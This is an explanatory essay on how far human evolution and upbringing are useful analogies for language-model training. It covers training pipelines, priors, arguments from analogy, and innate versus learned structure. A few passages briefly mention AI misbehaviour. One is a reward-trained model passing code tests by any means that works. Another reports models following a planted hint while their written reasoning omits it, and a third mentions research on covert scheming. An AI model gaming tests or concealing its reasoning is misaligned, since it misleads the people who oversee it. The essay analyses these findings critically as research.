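# Human analogies for machine learning: how far a model's training resembles human evolution and upbringing

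## How a person and a language model are each formed

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Its makers set up a large network of adjustable numbers instead of writing the rules it follows. An automatic procedure then changes these numbers, over hundreds of thousands of small steps, until the network predicts existing text well. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models.

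People who explain language models often compare their training to human evolution, childhood or schooling. From these comparisons they draw practical conclusions, such as that a model will pick up goals nobody gave it, or that a careful upbringing will give it decent values. These conclusions are only as sound as the comparisons behind them. To judge the comparisons, a reader needs to know how a person and a model are each formed, without assuming in advance which stages correspond.

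### The history of a person

A person's formation begins with natural selection. Members of a species differ slightly in their genes, and variants that help their carriers survive and have young become more common in the next generation. Over an enormous number of generations, this process produced the human genome, the full set of DNA a child inherits from its parents, without a designer. Parents do not pass on what they learn, such as how to play chess, through their DNA.

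Human brain development begins in gestation and lasts at least two decades, according to *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*. New neurons form mostly before birth. Synapses, the connections between neurons, multiply quickly in the first year and reach peaks between ages two and four and again in adolescence. Pruning, the removal of synapses, peaks between ages two and ten. An adult has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Intersection of Brain Development and Paediatric Diffuse Midline Gliomas*. That number hardly changes after infancy, even though the brain grows fivefold by adulthood. *Physical biology of human brain development* attributes almost all of this growth to new connections and to the insulation around nerve fibers.

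Much of the brain's development consists of overproduction followed by removal. The developing brain generates more neurons than it needs, and programmed cell death removes the surplus, as *Early life shifts in cortical inhibitory–excitatory balance underlies sensitive periods* describes. Experience affects what remains, and *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* distinguishes two ways this happens. In experience-expectant plasticity, circuits prepare for input that practically every member of the species will encounter, such as light, while experience-dependent plasticity responds to an individual's circumstances. Rhesus macaques provide an example of the first kind. Synapses in their primary visual cortex start multiplying rapidly two months before term, and monkeys delivered early, which therefore see light early, produce synapses at the same rate as the others. Their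 synapses do seem to mature faster, so the light has some effect beyond the built-in timetable.

Learning also starts before birth. *Understanding variability in full-term newborns' fNIRS data* explains that hearing begins to work between the 18th and 24th week of gestation, and that from then on the fetus hears its mother's voice through tissue and fluid. These remove most of what distinguishes one consonant from another but leave enough rhythm and melody for the fetus to learn from. Newborns recognise the language their mothers spoke during the last trimester and prefer it to others, according to *Predicting language outcome at birth*. They also prefer speech to equally complex sounds that resemble it, regardless of which language they heard in the womb. A newborn therefore already has both inherited and learned dispositions, and telling them apart takes experiments of this sort. For that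 reason, "lifetime learning" has to mean everything an animal or person learns between conception and death.

A person learns the rest from other people. Languages, tools, recipes, proofs and laws accumulate over generations, and each child learns some of them by watching, copying, asking and going to school. Culture is also inherited, but through learning, so a discovery can spread within a single lifetime.

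### The history of a language model

Large commercial developers disclose little about how they train their models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety and capability document that accompanies a release, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A few paragraphs of it describe training. Anthropic used a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then post-trained the models toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Groups that release everything give a much better view of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from start to finish, the largest with about 375 billion weights.

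Weights are adjustable numbers that each set how strongly one signal inside the network affects another. Before any weight has a value, the designers choose the architecture, which covers the kind of network, the number of layers and how the layers connect. The K2-Horizon team kept the transformer, the standard design for language models, and gave its largest model 61 layers. It took the dimensions of three of its smaller models from an existing family, Qwen3. It made many other choices by running trials on small networks and extrapolating from the results.

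Developers then set the weights to random values, so the network at first outputs gibberish. The open model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, started with weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, changes that. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network's only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so an untrained network, which assigns about the same probability to each, gives the right token a chance of roughly one in 250,000. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 12.4 for a probability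 of one in 250,624, 0.7 for a probability of one half, and zero for certainty.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight *w*, a computer can calculate the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how much the loss would rise if *w* rose by a tiny amount. The procedure then moves every weight a small step downhill:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The K2-Horizon team used a refined version of this rule and computed each step from about 34 million tokens. The largest model trained for about 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, a good part of it machine-written. The model learns some grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because weights that capture them give better predictions and the steps downhill lead toward such weights.

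A middle stage continues the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It also extends the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same sequence of stages at a smaller scale, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and then a stage for long documents.

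Post-training, the later stages of training, uses examples and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In training by example, the model learns to predict demonstrations of good answers. In training by reward, it attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the weights shift to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five separate copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Merging their weights into one model took a few minutes, and the team then used demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

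Other teams order these steps differently. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models trained first on demonstrations, then with rewards for answers that a program can check, and then on which of two answers is preferable. The smaller model went through one more stage, guided by a published charter of principles. The team added images and sound only after the models had learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, whereas a child sees and hears for years before learning to read.

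Some of what engineers do to a model has no counterpart in a human life, such as merging five copies of it or returning it to an earlier state. The K2-Horizon team saved the weights about every 250 steps, so it could resume training from an earlier save when the loss became unstable.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It still adapts to whatever is in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. A model shown three examples of an invented code, for instance, may well continue the pattern. This adaptation disappears when the context is cleared. Anthropic's September system card gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for the two models it covers, so later news can reach them only through the context.

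### What a learner expects before it looks

Children and networks both go beyond their data, and the data alone cannot determine how they do it. For example, suppose two people each watch a coin land heads three times in a row. Each coin is either fair or has two heads. The first person got theirs as change in a shop and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has two heads. The second got theirs from a magician and puts the chance at 50%.

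A fair coin gives three heads one time in eight, and a two-headed coin gives them every time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures with what each person thought at the start:

First person: (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × ⅛) ≈ 7%

Second person: (0.50 × 1) ÷ (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × ⅛) ≈ 89%

The two people saw the same three heads and made no errors of reasoning, yet one still thinks the coin is probably fair while the other is fairly sure it is not. They disagree only because they started with different priors. A prior is what a learner is disposed to expect before it sees the data. More data can bring the two into agreement. The first person needs seven heads in a row to think a trick coin more likely than not, and ten to be about as confident as the second was after three. A single tail would convince both that the coin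 is fair. But a person who had put the chance of a trick coin at exactly zero would never come to believe in one, however many heads came up.

The definition says "the data in question" because a prior is always relative to some data. What a person inherits is prior to everything they learn, but by age twenty, what they have already learned is also part of their prior for the next lesson. Likewise, a model's architecture and random starting weights are its prior for pretraining, and its pretrained weights are part of its prior for post-training. This is one reason researchers can disagree about which human process pretraining resembles, even when they are looking at the same pipeline.

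Inductive bias, the broader notion, is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Given the sequence 2, 4, 8, someone who sees doubling expects 16 next, while someone who sees steps of two, four and then six expects 14. The three numbers fit both patterns equally well, so the preference has to come from the learner. The coin-watchers could have written down their bias as a percentage, but a neural network's bias isn't explicit. It comes from the architecture, the starting weights, the step rule and the order of the data, and researchers mostly find out what it is by training the network and observing its behaviour.

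Generalisation is the effect of training in some situations on behaviour in others, and it can be good or bad. If adults praise a child for tidying up at nursery, she may start to tidy at home, or she may learn to tidy only while an adult is watching. Both habits fit the praise she got. Similarly, a model that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests could learn to write correct code or to pass the tests by any means that works. Both behaviours earn the same reward as long as the code passes.

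### Turing's child machine

The comparison between the two histories is about as old as the computer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganized machine" and discussed educating such machines through rewards and punishments. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) divided an adult mind into three components: its initial state, such as at birth, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. He estimated that programming an adult mind directly might take sixty people fifty years at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, so he proposed to program a child's mind instead and then teach it. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank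 sheets."

Turing thought nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and because a person who has traced the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. The third correspondence is the loosest of the three, because an experimenter can use a theory of what went wrong to choose the next change, and natural selection has no equivalent.

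Turing proposed teaching each version of the machine with rewards and punishments. A reward signal would make the events before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely to. He had taught one machine a few things this way, but he said the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language for giving orders. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, and people who train language models are still in roughly that position.

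Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook has held up less well. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) traces it to behaviourism, the dominant psychology of his day, and stresses instead the "developmental start-up software" with which a learner begins. The finding that newborns prefer speech, whatever language they heard in the womb, supports this criticism. Turing did allow, however, that a builder might put a complete system of logical inference into the child machine from the start.

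Practice has also moved a long way from Turing's proposal. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, contrasts today's pretrained models with the machines Turing had in mind, which people would raise like children. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, point out that a model now acquires broad capabilities first, and most of the work on its values comes afterwards. They take up a recent proposal called "model raising", in which training would teach values from the first token.

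Pretraining has no obvious place in Turing's scheme. It could count as education, although no teacher picks the lessons one by one, or as the "other experience" on his list. It could also count as heredity, since it produces the state from which all later training starts. The choice matters because people now use the comparison to forecast what models will do in situations that nobody has tested. Knowledge of people can help with such a forecast only where a stage of training and a stage of human life work by the same causes, rather than merely look alike. This leaves the question of which parts of human evolution and upbringing, if any, help predict how a trained model will behave.

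## When an argument from analogy is sound, and the errors on both sides

A person who expects a language model to do something because people do it is arguing from analogy. In such an argument, one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in some known ways. The source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too.

Arguments from analogy have a mixed record, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrate. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that they had inhabitants. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann found that a compound chemically similar to morphine made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine.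 He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. Reid had the longer list of similarities, so counting similarities doesn't distinguish a good analogy from a bad one.

### What makes an analogy hold

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 to write an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the cases, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations connect the features within one case. Reid's argument is strong horizontally, but it is weak vertically because he had no account of what a moon or a spinning axis has to do with life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that no essential property or cause in the source be known to be missing from the target. Early theorists of heat, for example, borrowed from the theory of fluids, in which the amount of fluid stays constant.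 In Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

Her causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He knew that metal points attract electricity, guessed that they would also attract lightning, and called for an experiment to find out. Nobody knew of a cause linking the twelve properties to the attraction to metal points, but they occurred together reliably enough to make the guess worth testing.

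The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the best-known account of how people draw analogies, which she calls structure mapping. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes how people match the relations in two cases, whether or not the objects themselves look alike. If a relation belongs to the shared system but is known in only one case, people infer that it may hold in the other too, which is called a "candidate inference". They prefer systems connected by relations such as cause to collections of separate matches. But people first have to think of the right comparison, and surface likeness strongly affects whether they do. In one experiment, participants were asked for a persuasive analogy for a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% thought of the film and used it, compared with 30% when there was little surface likeness.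 A chatbot's conversation looks very human on the surface, so comparisons with people will come to mind easily, whether or not they are sound.

A close structural match can mislead too. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is colder than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it matches Antarctica better than ancient Mars does. But cold hinders life, and ancient Mars was the more promising place for it. A score based only on structural match would wrongly favor present-day Mars because it ignores whether each factor helps or hinders life.

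The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) therefore starts with the vertical relations. The person making the argument must first state exactly how the known features of the source are connected with the further feature. There must then be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference in the way. Geometry provides a clean example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Call the sides of the rectangle *a* and *b*. The perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, the area is *ab*, and the result follows because positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. For a box, the surface area fixes *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, and the product of those three terms is the square of the volume:

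*ab* × *bc* × *ca* = (*abc*)²

The same principle applies, so the three terms must be equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy is sound because the reason for the first result also holds in three dimensions.

Comparisons between people and models seldom allow a proof, but they can borrow the procedure. Hesse's and Bartha's conditions supply the first three of these checks, and Franklin's practice supplies the last:

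1. Name the cause in the human case.
2. Show that the same cause is at work in the model.
3. Ask whether any known difference between the two would block it.
4. Derive a prediction that could turn out to be false.

A comparison that falls short may still have a true conclusion, and it may still be a good reason to investigate.

### Two students of competitive programming

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made such a comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He wanted to explain why models that did so well on hard tests could be so unreliable in ordinary work. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

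Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

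It's a persuasive story, but it doesn't establish why the heavily drilled student has the worse career. The drilling may have put contest tricks in the place of general understanding. It may also have cost time, since the student could have spent those hours building software or working with other people. Or perhaps the drilling did no harm and the other student was simply more talented. The way Sutskever set up the story practically guarantees a difference in talent. Suppose that a contest result is the sum of talent and whatever practice adds:

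result = talent + *f*(hours)

Here *f* rises with the number of hours. If two students get similar results and one of them practised a hundredth as long, that student must have more talent, and would probably have the better career even if drilling were harmless. Sutskever's own explanation also suggests a difference in talent. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever said such people have "it", and recalled a fellow undergraduate who did.

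Whether a model shares the cause depends on whether that cause is talent or drilling. A lack of talent could explain a narrow model only if the network was a poor learner to begin with. Sutskever does believe something like this, since he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", but in that case less drilling would not help. Drilling has a clearer counterpart. Sutskever says that companies have teams that keep producing new training tasks, and he suspects that they draw inspiration from the tests they want the model to look good on. Rewarding success on such tasks could well teach the model tricks that work only there. The remedy would then be more varied tasks, whereas a network that lacks "it" needs a better way of learning.

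Part of the argument fails because of known differences between a student and a model. Lost time matters less to a model than to a student, who has only one youth. The K2-Horizon team, for example, trained separate copies of its model on different skills and then merged them. It is less clear how pretraining affects the argument. A model has learned from trillions of tokens before any drilling, and Patel suggested that this was rather like starting with the 10,000 hours of practice already done. Sutskever replied that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. If he is right, his story has no counterpart for the largest stage of a model's training, so we can't tell from it whether such broad training keeps a model from becoming narrow.

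The story leads to a prediction that could fail. A developer could take two copies of one pretrained model, train one on a hundred times as many contest problems as the other, and then test both on contest problems and on programming work that looks nothing like a contest. If drilling makes models narrow, the heavily drilled copy should do better on the contest problems but no better on the other work, and perhaps worse. If it does clearly better on both, that is evidence against the drilling explanation. Talent can't explain the result, because the two copies start with identical weights. Nobody can run this experiment on a student, because the same student can't both do the 10,000 hours of practice and skip them. Sutskever's analogy is a decent reason to run it on models, but only evidence of this kind can show whether drilled models are narrow.

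### Claiming too much likeness

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that aren't human. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes already mocked it, saying that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They describe the habit as automatic, even in people with technical expertise.

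The human analogy causes trouble, for example, when people interpret a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. These steps may never have been a report of how the model got its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted a hint to the answer in an exam question. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written steps mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. Some people interpreted this as an attempt to deceive. A student who copied an answer and then wrote out a false derivation would be deceiving the examiner, but if a model's steps were never such a report, a missing hint doesn't show that the model was concealing anything.

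A related mistake is to infer a shared cause from shared behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute illustrate it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which her observers thought was a phrase she had composed herself. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. He also asked whether chimpanzees had only learned that a flurry of signs for food or tickles brought the treat sooner. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

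Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in early research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Because they take the risk seriously, they want researchers to use control conditions and state clearly which mundane explanations an experiment rules out.

Sutskever's example of the two bugs contains a small case of the same mistake. When a user points out the second bug, the model produces effusive agreement and dismay at its own error. A person who responded that way would usually have understood the error, which would help them avoid repeating it. A model can produce the apology because apologies follow corrections in its training text, even if nothing has changed that would prevent the first bug from returning.

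People make the same inference from test results. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that a person who can do one intellectually demanding task can probably do many others, but that this reasoning fails for machines. It works for people because human abilities tend to go together, and a model's abilities need not follow the same pattern. Current models can do a great many tasks, but establishing that requires testing them on those tasks.

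People can also choose the human stage that suits their conclusion, such as childhood to make language models look wasteful with text, or prehistory to make them look efficient. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* gives both of these usual comparisons. A child learns language from roughly 100 million words, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, some 3,000 times as many. But a single line of ancestors, at 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, took in about 730 billion words, more than GPT-3 did. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the choice between them should depend on whether the words an ancestor heard shaped the descendant's brain in anything like the way training text shapes a model's weights. People need to settle that before they compare totals.

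People can also apply the analogy in reverse and see themselves as language models. *LLMorphism* (2026) is named for this tendency, which it distinguishes from the much older idea that thinking is a form of information processing. Here too, the fact that humans and models both produce fluent language is poor evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Claiming too little likeness

Fear of anthropomorphism leads to errors of its own. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to what other animals have in common with humans. He gave the example of Binti Jua, a gorilla at a Chicago zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed this to a confused maternal instinct, since keepers had taught her parenting skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal pointed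 out that nobody explains a person's rescue of an injured dog this way, even if that person grew up around a kennel and was praised for being kind to animals.

Critics have sometimes objected, in much the same way, that neural networks able to learn a new category from a single example can do so only after extensive training on other material. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) replies that people who can reproduce an unfamiliar written character after one look have also had a great deal of practice, all of it outside the laboratory.

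De Waal's positive argument, however, does not carry over to AI. He reasons that if two closely related species act alike, similar mental processes are probably behind it, because that is simpler than assuming a large mental gap across a small evolutionary distance. Unlike a gorilla, a model shares no ancestors with humans. It learns from human writing, but writing records what people said and very little of how their brains produced it. Anyone who accuses a sceptic about AI of anthropodenial therefore needs separate evidence of a shared cause.

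Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring others against an inflated picture of human ability. He applies it to the complaint that networks need too many examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Common sense might count those ten minutes as one example, but Buckner suggests counting them as tens of thousands, though he admits that it's hard to decide which features of human perception to include.

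Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a language model has no real grasp of a question, because survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also shift with wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a language model the same labelling instruction in several phrasings. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no clear difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) adds that models' labels generally vary more between prompts on texts that human coders also label differently, so some of the instability comes from ambiguous texts. These findings don't show that wording affects people and models through the same mechanism or to the same degree. To find out whether models are more sensitive,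 researchers would have to give people the same rewordings.

A comparison can also set the human standard too low. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared physicians' replies to 195 medical questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's replies to the same questions. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Replies on a public forum hardly show doctors at their best, so the study gives little evidence of how ChatGPT would compare with a careful consultation.

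A fair comparison also has to separate performance (what a system does on a given occasion) from competence (its underlying knowledge or capacity). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

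In Firestone's AI case, image networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A network of this kind has to pick from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict. The mislabelling is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the networks process images in an entirely different way from humans.

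Fair tests can also confirm differences between people and models. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Limited visual acuity didn't explain the failure, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone accepts it as a real gap in the abilities of networks of that type.

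Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers tend to apply the distinction to language models in one direction only. They readily suspect that a model succeeded without having the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether a model that failed has it. Millière and Rathkopf call this neglected possibility "auxiliary oversight", meaning that something other than the ability under test caused the failure. For example, one experiment found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

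Explaining a failure by appealing to hidden competence risks excusing every failure, and the explanation is only a guess until someone tests it. Lampinen's result is convincing because he changed the suspected factor and the failure went away.

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf identify is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a solution isn't genuine if people would have reached it differently. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way. They are right about this, but it doesn't help anyone forecast a model's behaviour from human behaviour. A model that adds by a different method will probably make different mistakes, so a teacher's experience of where children go wrong will be a poor guide to the model's errors.

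### The case for dropping the comparison

Because human analogies can go wrong in so many ways, some researchers would rather avoid them. Ibrahim and Cheng grant that human-based assumptions are often useful but argue that they may hold research back, such as the assumptions that a model must reason in natural language and that developers should evaluate it on tests made for people. Martin Monperrus, who writes about automatic program repair, considers the human standard mostly obsolete, because in most digital work matching a human is now the minimum. Grimmer compares ordinary neural networks to submarines, which move very well underwater but which nobody studies to learn about fish. A biologist who wants a machine that helps explain fish should build a robot fish with the features under study, and Grimmer thinks that scientists who want a model of the human mind should take the same approach.

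These objections are strongest against using humans as the standard for judging models. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can repair software can test it on software. Grimmer's objection is mainly to using AI to learn about people, though if a biologist can learn nothing about fish from a submarine, fish won't help predict the submarine's behaviour either. Humans are still useful as a source of hypotheses. De Waal recommends using anthropomorphism this way with chimpanzees. An observer who suspects that a chimpanzee is giving a false alarm to distract others from stolen food can work out what would count as evidence of deception and then look for it. Millière and Rathkopf likewise treat human abilities as a starting template for investigating models, which researchers should revise as they learn how models work.

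An analogy can mislead a field and still be useful to it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they give off for the patterns of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory eventually supplied an entirely different explanation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the analogy had given physicists definite expectations, and that they made new discoveries against that background. A comparison between people and models that is too vague to be wrong would not give researchers such expectations.

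## What the genome passes on and what a model starts with

A newborn's brain and an untrained network both have some structure before they learn anything from the world. The inherited part of the brain's structure has to pass through DNA, which could list only a small part of the brain's wiring, as a short calculation shows.

### The arithmetic of the genomic bottleneck

DNA is a long chain of units called base pairs, each of one of four kinds. Telling four kinds apart takes two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so its capacity is:

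3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 0.75 gigabytes

Some people instead give the size as 3 gigabytes, which is the size of the sequence as a plain text file. Such a file uses eight bits for each letter, though two are enough. Each person also carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

A complete list of the brain's connections would be far larger. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, works with 10¹¹ neurons and about 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. To record where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The whole list then comes to:

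10¹⁴ × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 620,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador rounds the genome up to 1 gigabyte and says the shortfall is at least a million-fold, which is slightly more than his figures support. A SciTechDaily article about his laboratory's work gives a factor of 400,000. The exact factor doesn't matter much. *Lost in translation* works through an estimate that allows each synapse a single bit, which is implausibly little, and the list is still about 17,000 times too big for the genome.

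This limit on inheritance is called the genomic bottleneck, and it does not apply to some animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A full list of its connections would take about 58,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

The arithmetic rules out an inherited list of connections, so the human genome has to work by rules. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Real developmental rules also leave room for chance, so one genome can produce many different brains, a point that Zador's laboratory took up in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024). This limit leaves open how much a newborn can do, because a short rule can produce complicated behaviour.

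### What animals can do without learning

Zador's main claim is that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He thinks newborn animals can do a great deal.

Part of his evidence is that young animals have little time to learn. Squirrels only months old leap between trees, foals walk a few hours after birth, and spiders hunt from the start. Even a very good learning algorithm would have little to learn from in a few hours. Other reactions look specific to the dangers a species faces. For example, rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to a shape that looms over them, as a bird of prey would.

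An ability that appears soon after birth could still be learned, since some learning happens before birth. Zador's best example largely avoids this problem because it separates genes from upbringing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents.

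Zador also explains why evolution would favour innate skill. He imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and another that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. A later paper from his laboratory, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, supplies a simple formula for what the delay costs:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))]

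Here *p* is the probability that an animal is still alive, *c* is the share of the time it does the right thing, and *α* sets how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose *α* is 0.1, each step is a day, and the second, slower species improves steadily over 30 days. About 94% of the first species would survive the month, compared with about 45% of the second. The second species can do better only if learning eventually raises its *c* above that of the first, which happens when the environment changes faster than genes can adapt. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

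Inheritance and learning often contribute to the same skill. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but their contents depend on where the rat is. Zador calls the innate part a scaffolding and suggests that human language may work similarly.

Zador's claim that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome is reasonable for insects and other short-lived animals. Its implications for people are much less clear, and Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning.

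### Squeezing a network through a small genome

It isn't obvious how a genome that can't list the connections could give an animal a specific skill such as web-building. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could do this for an artificial network. They used a large network, corresponding to the brain, to perform a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller network to correspond to the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a short binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular markers that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

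Training alternates between the two:

1. The large network trains briefly on the task.
2. The small network trains to reproduce the large network's weights as well as it can.
3. The small network generates a complete new set of weights, and the large network starts again from those.

In the digit experiment, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times. The large network learns the task in an inner loop, and the "genome" changes in a slower outer loop. The small network has too few weights to store every connection, so it has to capture regularities. The test is a new network's performance at "birth", before any further training.

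| Task | Compression | Accuracy with random weights | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers encoded 636,010 weights. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged. The method also worked on two video games, in which a network learns from its score. In BeamRider, one of the games, performance at "birth" stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

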